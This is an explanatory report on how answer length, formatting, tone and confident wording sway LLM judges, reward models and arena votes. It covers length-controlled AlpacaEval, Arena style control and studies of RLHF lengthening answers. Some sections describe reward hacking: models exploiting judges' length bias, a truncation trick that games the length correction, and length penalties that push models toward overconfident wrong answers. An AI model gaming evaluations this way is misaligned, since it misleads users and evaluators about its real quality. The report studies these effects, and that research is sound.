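Hu and colleagues divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on things like whether the answer is correct, consistent and inoffensive, but not on its length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy. This measure rises when an answer covers more varied material, but not when it repeats itself. On their account, the answer with the higher quality wins, so longer answers win because they usually contain more information.

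One experiment tested this with GPT-4 as both writer and judge, on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against a fixed set of answers. The judge compared each new answer with GPT-4's ordinary answer to the same prompt, so a win rate of 50% would mean it preferred neither overall. Repeating the ordinary answer three times in a row, which tripled its length but added no information, brought the win rate below 50%. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details did much worse than the ordinary ones. LLM judges are known to favor longer answers, but this one didn't favor answers that were longer only because of padding.

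Changing the amount of information had a large effect. When GPT-4 was the judge, answers written to be detailed won 65.8% of the time and concise ones 16.0%. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25 people who worked in technology or did research. These people chose the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%.

To see how much of this came from length, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five new sets of reference answers, each in a different 200-word range, and compared each answer with a reference from the same range. The human raters' win rate for concise answers rose from 10.8% to 29.6%, and for detailed answers it fell from 61.6% to 56.0%. Matching the lengths removed about half of the detailed answers' lead over 50%. Not all of that drop can be attributed to bias, because the new references for long answers were also fuller, which reduced the detailed answers'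 advantage in information.

The five sets also show what happens as answers keep growing. Hu and colleagues compared each with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, again with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Average words | Information (conditional entropy) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 364 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 414 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 435 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 447 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 456 | 67.0% |

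The longest answers had about six times as many words as the shortest but only a quarter more information by this measure. The win rate kept rising until answers reached about 700 words, well after the growth in information had slowed, and then fell. A judge that rewarded length alone would have kept preferring longer answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers were less desirable, for example because they were less consistent. But they define desirability by whether the judge accepts the answer, so this explanation would fit any drop in the win rate.

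A larger problem for judging usefulness is that information mass includes information the reader doesn't need. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the task was to say whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. The long answer probably contained more information, but someone who wanted a yes or no would have had to read several paragraphs to find it. The 25 raters were also judging answers to other people's questions, so they may have cared less about reading time than someone who needed the answer. That would make the concise answers look worse than they are.

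### How training turns a mild preference into much longer answers

The human preference for length matters more because models are trained on it. Singhal and colleagues traced the preference for length through the stages of RLHF, using three sets of comparisons and starting from 7B Llama models that had already been through SFT. In the first set, WebGPT, people chose between responses. In the second, preferences came from upvotes on the technical question site Stack Exchange. In the third, RLCD, a language model was instructed to write the worse response, for example by being told to be unhelpful.

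| Comparisons | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

In WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance. The reward model trained on their choices gave scores that correlated strongly with length (0.72) among answers to the same question. RLHF then more than doubled the answers' length.

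The reward models seem to have relied on length because it was easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues measured each model's confidence on every pair of answers in its training data. Confidence was low for most pairs. The models were confident mainly about pairs in which the longer answer had won, and when they were confident but wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher. Length is a simple feature that predicts people's preferences weakly but better than chance, whereas detecting a factual error takes knowledge that a small reward model may lack.

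When raters take length as a sign of quality, RLHF teaches the model to write longer answers, because that is easier to learn than being right more often. A rater can only choose between the two answers on the screen, so a mild preference for length changes only a few votes, but training on those votes can make every answer longer.

To find out how much of the improvement came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and compared their scores before and after RLHF within each group. For WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. That figure is unreliable because RLHF had lengthened the answers so much that few new ones could be compared with old ones of similar length. When the researchers kept the model closer to its starting point, the share rose to 15%. On Stack Exchange, where answers were already near the maximum length, about half of the gain was unrelated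 to length.

They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer's length was to a target, which was longer than the SFT model's average. Although this reward ignored what the answers said, models trained with it beat the SFT model about as often as models trained with ordinary RLHF: 56% against 58% on WebGPT, 59% against 58% on Stack Exchange, and 64% against 63% on RLCD.

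This result does not show that people reward length itself. The raters were OpenAI models standing in for people, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such raters may be biased towards length themselves. The simulated raters also didn't simply choose longer answers. When the researchers took eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, its win rate was 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those from the models trained for length. Picking the longest answer helped only on Stack Exchange, where the win rate was 57%.

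Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the SFT model explains the difference. The penalty discourages repetition and other strange text, so the easiest remaining way to write a longer answer may be to describe things more fully. Without the penalty, the length-trained models did worse on all three sets. If this is right, training for length made the answers better by making them more informative, and they won the votes because of the added information.

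RLHF does not always make answers longer. Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models on data in which longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, the language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and beat the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted human choices with only 52.6% accuracy, close to guessing, so reward models apparently learn little from this dataset apart from length. On RLCD, the reward still had a 0.62 correlation with length after balancing.

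Later reward models also give longer answers higher scores. Hu and colleagues used ten widely used reward models to score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. A language model can also learn to write longer answers without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, and it lengthened a 7B Tülu model's average answer from 204 words to 283. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO raised this model's win rate by 4.7 percentage points, or by 3.2 points when the reference answers were of similar length.

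A developer could instead subtract points for length during training, but this can remove useful material along with the padding. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3B Llama model with RLHF and length penalties of different strengths. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose slightly. The 95% interval for the final trivia accuracy, over four training runs, was 29% to 52%, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty pushed the model to sound sure rather than express doubt, which takes extra words.

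## How do length-controlled and style-controlled win rates work?

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Style control extends the estimate to formatting. Unlike penalising length during training, these corrections don't change how the model writes. Both come from a regression on existing comparisons, so neither needs new votes or rewritten answers. OpenAI corrected its Reddit results for length in a similar way in 2020.

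### The regression behind length control

The 805 instructions in AlpacaEval resemble requests that people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early fine-tuned model from Stanford. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. An LLM judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

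AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because people in their data showed a preference for longer answers similar to the automatic judge's. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise a model's win rate substantially by making its answers longer, probably by more than they could have with human raters.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. Since the baseline is the same for every model, the formula simplifies to

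P(win) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

Here logistic(x) means 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the three terms add up to the log-odds of a win.

The first term, θ, is the model's strength relative to the baseline.

The second term is the effect of length. For each instruction, d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. It equals 0.76 at a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, and it never exceeds 1. The coefficient φ sets the size of the effect.

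The third term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction, where γ measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline and ψ measures how much the tested model's results depend on that. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo is unusually good at coding, most models will lose more often on coding instructions. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the win probabilities across instructions. Suppose a model has θ = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and difficulty has no effect. Its raw log-odds are −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.21, which gives a win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the win rate is 40%.

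The adjusted score still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns 40% into 60%. Dividing a win rate by the length of the answers would not preserve these properties.

Dubois and colleagues estimate each instruction's difficulty from all the models together, then fit the other parameters separately for each model, so that adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. Each model therefore has its own φ, which depends on whether the model does better on instructions where its answer is long relative to the baseline's. Those may also be the instructions where its answers contain the most information.

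### What the correction does to scores

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models to answer either as concisely as possible while still giving all the necessary information, or in as much detail as possible. They compared each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answer. The last column of the table below converts the gap between the concise and detailed win rates to Elo points.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed | Gap in Elo points, raw → controlled |
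|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% | 313 → 68 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% | 125 → 2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% | 201 → 116 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% | 186 → 107 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 15.8% → 22.0% | 106 → 71 |

The correction removed nearly all of the gap for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but less than half for the other three. Claude 2.1's corrected score still rose from 25.3% under the standard prompt to 30.3% when it was asked for more detail.

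The remaining gap doesn't necessarily mean the correction failed. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 1.6 percentage points higher than with its ordinary answers when asked for more detail, but 8.1 points lower when asked to be concise, as one would expect if its shortest answers left out things the judge wanted. These tests show that the corrected score is harder to raise by asking for longer answers, but not how much of the original gain was undeserved.

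The correction also reordered the leaderboard. One of the raw leaders was a Mistral model that the company Snorkel had tuned with DPO. Its entry used the best of 16 answers to each instruction. GPT-4 (0613) was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that wrote much shorter answers:

| | Mistral (Snorkel) | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 2,616 | 1,140 | 2,049 |
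| Raw win rate | 34.9% | 15.8% | 50% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 30.0% | 30.2% | 50% |

Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the raw win rates gives the Mistral model a lead of about 182 Elo points over GPT-4 (0613), which means it would win 74% of direct comparisons. After the correction, the two models are level, with Mistral dropping eight places and GPT-4 (0613) rising twenty.

Measured in log-odds, about four fifths of this change came from raising the win rate of GPT-4 (0613), whose answers were further from the baseline's length than Mistral's. So the reversal depends mostly on an estimate of how well GPT-4 (0613) would do if its answers were nearly twice as long as usual. As a partial check on that estimate, asking the model for detailed answers raised its raw win rate from 15.8% to 23.2%, short of the estimated 30.2%. Dubois and colleagues don't give the length of those answers,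 which may still have been shorter than the baseline's.

Proprietary models generally gained on the leaderboard because their answers were shorter, and open models trained with RLHF fell the most in rank. Dubois and colleagues think this is consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's bias toward longer answers, since their developers could have optimized for the benchmark.

### Winning by cutting answers short

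A correction for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer could keep the answers that beat the baseline at a similar length and cut all the others to a few characters. The short answers would lose, but the regression would attribute their losses to their length, so it would predict a high win rate for answers as long as the baseline's.

Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4. The raw win rate was 3.7%, which is appropriately low because most of the answers were useless fragments. A simple version of the length correction raised it to 25.9%.

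Their defence is regularisation, a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value. The regression then attributes bad results to the model's weakness first, and only the remainder to length. This lowered the cheating model's score to 12.2%, with almost no effect on other models. The defence is only partial, because that score is still more than three times the raw one, though anyone who looked at the answers would spot the trick immediately.

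Dubois and colleagues compared their correction with simpler ones that others had suggested. A length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one on instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one on instructions where it is shorter. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's.

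| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise, ordinary and detailed answers | Percentage points gained by truncating bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced rate is easy to exploit because a few good answers can make up the entire "longer" group and count for half the score. The length-normalised rate resists truncation better than the method Dubois and colleagues chose, but it does worse in the other two columns and is harder to interpret.

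### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The same kind of regression also works on Arena's votes, which come from people. LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, when many users were puzzled that the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Style control adds four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the length of each answer in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists.

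For each feature, LMSYS takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

This makes the difference relative to the answers' lengths. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are practically the same length, and the formula gives a difference of 0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but the formula gives 0.33. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that the coefficients are comparable.

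Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena estimates one coefficient per feature, shared by all models. Because each model also has its own strength score, the length coefficient mainly reflects how much more often model A beats model B when A writes more than it usually does against B.

| Feature | Coefficient | Elo points per standard deviation | Coefficient when controlling only length or only formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
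| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

Suppose two models are evenly matched, and one gives an answer that is longer by one standard deviation of the length feature. Its log-odds of winning rise from 0 to 0.249, so its chance of winning the vote is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.249)), or 56%. This is equivalent to a gain of about 43 Elo points. If the answer also had one standard deviation more of each of lists, headers and bold text, it would gain another 13 points and win 58% of the time.

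An advantage of 43 points is small next to the 301-point lead of the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3, but it can matter a lot among leading models with similar scores. Before the correction, the first five models in this table were tied for sixth place:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
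| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

With both corrections, they ranged from 4th to 18th. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell furthest, and Claude 3 Opus, which had been ten places below them, overtook both. On a set of harder prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th. The new order better matched the experience of the users who had complained, though that doesn't prove it was right.

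### Current practice

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Its other leaderboards, such as web development and images, have only one version. The style-controlled version appears to be the default for text. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena made an exception for search in August 2025, showing results from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default because style affected votes differently there.

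The list of features has grown. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduced a version that also corrects for emojis and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it interrupts with a comparison between two randomly chosen models. It found that these voters favored the answer on the left and also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so it added a term to the regression for each bias.

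Anyone can rerun the calculation with different features, because LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the code behind the leaderboards public.

In September 2025, the data company Scale AI launched a rival arena with similar corrections. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes controls for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. With all three controls applied, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, mostly because of its long answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

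### Can the correction remove real merit?

Correcting for whether an answer appears on the left-hand side of the screen is easy to justify, since position doesn't affect an answer's quality. A length correction is harder to justify because adding something useful to an answer usually makes it longer.

Suppose models A and B give equally good answers of the same length to half of all prompts, and each wins 50% of the time. On the other half, A adds a warning that the user needs, which makes its answers longer, and it wins 70% of the time. A's raw win rate is therefore 60%. A regression on these votes would find that A wins half of the comparisons at equal length and more when its answers are longer, so its length-controlled win rate would be 50%. This correction would remove all of A's real advantage. If A had instead added padding that impressed voters, the lengths and votes could be the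 same, and the correction would then be the same too.

More votes would not solve this problem, because a regression can separate length from content only if it includes some measure of content or if someone varies length independently. Part of the apparent effect of length may be due to information, which the regression doesn't measure, just as most of the apparent effect of formatting in Arena was due to length. When LMSYS corrected only for formatting, the three formatting coefficients added up to 0.211, or about 37 Elo points. Adding length to the regression cut this to 13 points.

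LMSYS acknowledges this, calling its analysis "still observational". It gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. It said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

The correction can also be too weak. If a model writes longer answers to questions it can't answer correctly, those answers will often lose, even with a judge that favors length. The regression will then underestimate how much length helps, and the model's other long answers will keep some of the advantage they get from length. So the model's win rate without length bias may be lower than both the raw and corrected figures.

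Scale AI's control for loading time shows the same difficulty. Its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, since people are unlikely to enjoy waiting. Correcting for loading time alone moved the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to fourth, and the version that reasons at length before answering from second to seventh. But Scale AI also found that Claude's extra reasoning helped on difficult prompts. If a slow answer won because the reasoning improved it, correcting for the delay penalises the model for a real strength. Scale AI, too, warns that factors it didn't measure could explain the link between these features and votes.

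In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct a finished reward model for length by subtracting the average reward for answers of about the same length from each answer's score. This is right if true quality doesn't depend on length, an assumption they state explicitly. The method raised the accuracy of 33 reward models on a benchmark by an average of 3.11 percentage points, which suggests that the models had been giving length too much weight, but doesn't show that length deserved no weight.

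### Who wants answers of equal length?

Even a perfect estimate of the win rate at equal length would describe a comparison that users rarely face, because someone who chooses a wordy model gets wordy answers. If they wanted a yes or no, the correction removes the reward for the extra words but doesn't subtract anything for the time spent reading them. The correction also removes some of the credit for a long answer when the user wanted a thorough explanation, even though the long answer may be the useful one in that case.

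Dubois and colleagues call equal length a "simplifying assumption" and defend it on practical grounds. People usually think of an evaluation as describing a model, and a prompt can make the same model wordier or briefer. A score that goes from 22.9% to 64.3% because of one extra sentence in the prompt is a poor measure of the model itself. They also point out that a feature that predicts human preferences well can become a poor guide once developers optimise for it.

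This is a good argument for correcting a leaderboard that developers compete on. It is weaker as an argument about usefulness, because many people never ask for a different length, so a model's usual length affects how useful it is to them.

The length term also has the same φ for every instruction, even though a paragraph may be too much for a classification question and too little for a business plan. A model gets no direct credit for judging well how much to write.

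### Checking the correction against votes

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence for the corrected win rate is that it ranks models more like Chatbot Arena does. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between a model's positions on the two lists fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The improvement may partly be luck, since the p-value for the difference was 0.07, just above the usual threshold.

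Arena's voters also favored longer answers, and these rankings did not yet correct for that. Removing the length preference from AlpacaEval still brought it closer to Arena's rankings, probably because the LLM judge liked length more than people did, as judges did in Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons. Some developers may also have tuned their models to suit the judge's preference.

The higher correlation is good evidence that the corrected judge is a better substitute for Arena's voters, but it isn't independent evidence that the correction isolates quality, because the voters may make some of the same mistakes as the judge. A correction that removed the length preference entirely might lower the correlation with uncorrected votes.

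Dubois and colleagues treat Arena as a "silver standard" and say that its users may judge surface features instead of things that are harder to check, such as facts. They tested length control only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions, and it doesn't address the other faults of LLM judges.

### What happens when models train against a correction

A correction may also stop working once developers train models to do well on it. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where removing one bias from a reward model leads the trained model to exploit another. Length, confidence and agreement with the user all correlate to some extent with quality and with one another, so a model that no longer earns reward for length can still earn it for confidence or agreement.

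Their length penalty is an example. It made a small Llama model briefer, more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia. The model's confidence also became a worse predictor of whether it was right. RLHF without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' correction on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But prompts that need long answers and prompts that need short ones can cancel out in this average, and reward models are used to compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four most recent reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and three favored them more strongly than they had favored longer answers before. In one case, the correction lowered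 accuracy by 3.6 percentage points when a reward model was used to pick the best of several answers to each maths problem.

Reward models can also learn from their training data to overcorrect for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick right answers to school maths problems over wrong ones. The wrong answers averaged 184 words. The right ones came in two versions, a short one averaging 171 words and a long one that a language model had expanded to an average of 477. A reward model that scores answers on correctness should do equally well with both. An older model picked the right answer much more often when it was long, and was close to chance when it was short. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, picked the short wrong answer more often when the right one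 was long.

Evaluators could miss such problems because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, while a language model trained with it writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed collection can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, changing only the language model at the start of training can produce all of these outcomes, even though the reward model, the correction and the test data stay the same. They also surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence that it had removed a bias without strengthening another.

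Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena avoid part of this problem because they score answers that the finished model writes. A model that became much less accurate might lose votes if raters noticed. But neither reports how other features changed with the score. If a developer trains a model to write shorter answers and its length-controlled win rate goes up, the answers may have become better or only more confident.

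Agreement with the user can also vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posters who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A preference for length would therefore slightly favor answers that disagreed with the poster, and correcting for length would remove that advantage. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

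## How far do formatting, tone and confidence decide votes in chatbot arenas?

A regression on existing votes can't fully separate the effect of an answer's confidence and formatting from the effect of its quality. Researchers can separate them better by showing people versions of an answer that differ in presentation or in accuracy. In these experiments, presentation substantially affected people's judgments, including their judgments of fact. The effects in arena votes appear smaller, but the leading models' scores are now so close that small effects can change their ranking.

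### Confident wording hides mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five tuned models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the models to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers then marked which answers contained factual errors, and were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves, about 60 in each style.

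| Style | Answers crowd workers marked as wrong | Answers researchers marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, while the crowd workers found errors in less than a third as many. Cautious answers were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' percentages are rough because they are based on so few answers per style, and the researchers acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. But crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive answers even though they had been asked to look for them, which arena visitors are not.

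A separate group of crowd workers scored the answers for overall quality. Their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. Good answers may simply sound more assertive, but the answers written to be cautious got the lowest scores despite having the fewest errors. Refusals may account for some of this, because the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. (The table leaves refusals out.)

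Raters also seem to infer errors from their general impression of an answer. In another test, Hosking and colleagues paired a normal answer with one that the same model had written for a different question. Raters correctly marked the mismatched answer as irrelevant. They also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the question.

Complex language misled people less. Answers with long words and technical terms scored slightly higher for quality, and the researchers found errors in 18.6% of them, compared with 25.0% of answers in simple language. So a rater who treated complex wording as a sign of accuracy would have been right slightly more often than wrong.

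If confident answers get higher ratings, training on those ratings could make models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when their answers got similar quality scores. They call this preliminary evidence, since the two models differ in many other ways.

### Wrong, short or ungrammatical

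For Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, the question was which faults people punish most. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. In all, 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees judged a sample of 200 pairs. The scores below are in Elo points:

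| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1,041 | 1,138 |
| About three major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1,015 | 1,108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 |

Crowd workers penalized bad grammar slightly more than major factual errors. Their scores imply that an answer with major errors would beat a correct one half as long 58% of the time. The graduates' scores imply a 31% win rate for the same answer, though some types of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

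The crowd workers may have failed to read closely rather than preferred the wrong answers. Careless votes pull all scores toward the middle, and the crowd workers' scores spanned only 170 points, about half the graduates' range. Wu and Aji made voters wait 20 seconds before choosing, but that doesn't ensure that people read both answers. Arena visitors ask their own questions, so they may pay more attention. But an inattentive voter will notice broken grammar or a very short answer more easily than a false claim.

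### Lists, jargon and vagueness

People don't like every kind of polish. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o write two versions of each answer. It rewrote the answer to add a feature, such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

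Reward models chose the version with lists or similar structure 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. But people chose the version with added jargon only 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for reward models. They chose the padded version 33.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for reward models. Each human figure has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, which is too small to explain these gaps.

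The researchers tested vagueness on questions about language research and judged the answers themselves, because judging them took specialist knowledge. For each question, one answer made many general claims and the other explained a single point in depth. The reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time, much more often than the researchers preferred it. A model trained to score well on such a reward model could therefore learn habits that people dislike when they compare its answers with plainer ones.

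The reward models may have learned this from human choices in which jargon came with other qualities. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because its writer knew more about the subject. When only one answer was a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

Answers with a list beat answers without one 65.5% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of 111 Elo points and includes any benefit from length. In Arena's length-corrected regression, lists, headers and bold text together added only 13 points. That figure is for one standard deviation more of each feature, usually between two answers that both have some formatting, so it isn't directly comparable with the 111.

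Missing formatting can lower a model's rank in an arena. On Scale AI's arena, SEAL Showdown, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently use Markdown, the markup that a chat window turns into headings and lists. Correcting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth, but correcting for length and loading time as well moved it back to ninth.

A preference for lists may reflect usefulness, since someone following a recipe can find the next step faster in a numbered list. Confident wording has no such benefit if the claim is wrong, so the two shouldn't count as the same kind of bias, even if both win votes.

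### Tone and emojis in Arena's votes

In April 2025, LMArena added tone and the number of emojis in each answer to its style-control regression, after noticing that newer models sounded more emotional. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the tone of the chatbot's replies into five classes, ignoring what the user wrote. "Very positive" meant enthusiastic or very cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "negative" included slightly dismissive replies.

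| Tone | Win rate against neutral answers | Coefficient after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 63.7% | 0.029 |
| Positive | 58.6% | 0.015 |
| Neutral | – | −0.026 |
| Negative | 36.1% | −0.043 |
| Very negative | 54.0% | −0.003 |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones by the equivalent of 98 Elo points, which suggests that tone has a large effect. But this figure comes from raw win rates, so it also includes the effect of any differences in model strength and answer length. For example, the very positive answers may have won because they came from newer models.

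The coefficients, which control for the models' strengths and the other style features, are much smaller. If LMArena standardised the tone classes as it had the earlier features, an increase of one standard deviation in very positive tone corresponds to about 5 Elo points, compared with 41 for length. Leaving formatting out of the regression raises the figure for tone to 7. On this evidence, the effect of positive tone is modest, although LMArena describes it as strong.

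Emojis had a coefficient of −0.004 after controlling for tone and length, so they seem to have won no votes themselves. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, which LMArena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy the result.

The correction moved xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick down the rankings, and Anthropic's plainer Claude 3.7 up. LMArena warns that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Similarly, a refusal can sound dismissive, so part of the penalty for a negative tone may be a penalty for not answering.

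### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

That experimental version of Maverick had already caused a dispute. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said Maverick had a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, according to the announcement as quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog. The score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but Meta released a different version to the public.

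In its response of 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the released version to the arena and announced a policy change. AiNews reported that the released version ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta said it had optimised the experimental version for "conversationality".

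In the published battles, the experimental model wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Given LMArena's coefficients, length probably won it more votes than the emoticons did. But the two versions may also have differed in accuracy or in how well they followed requests, so the gap between them doesn't measure presentation alone.

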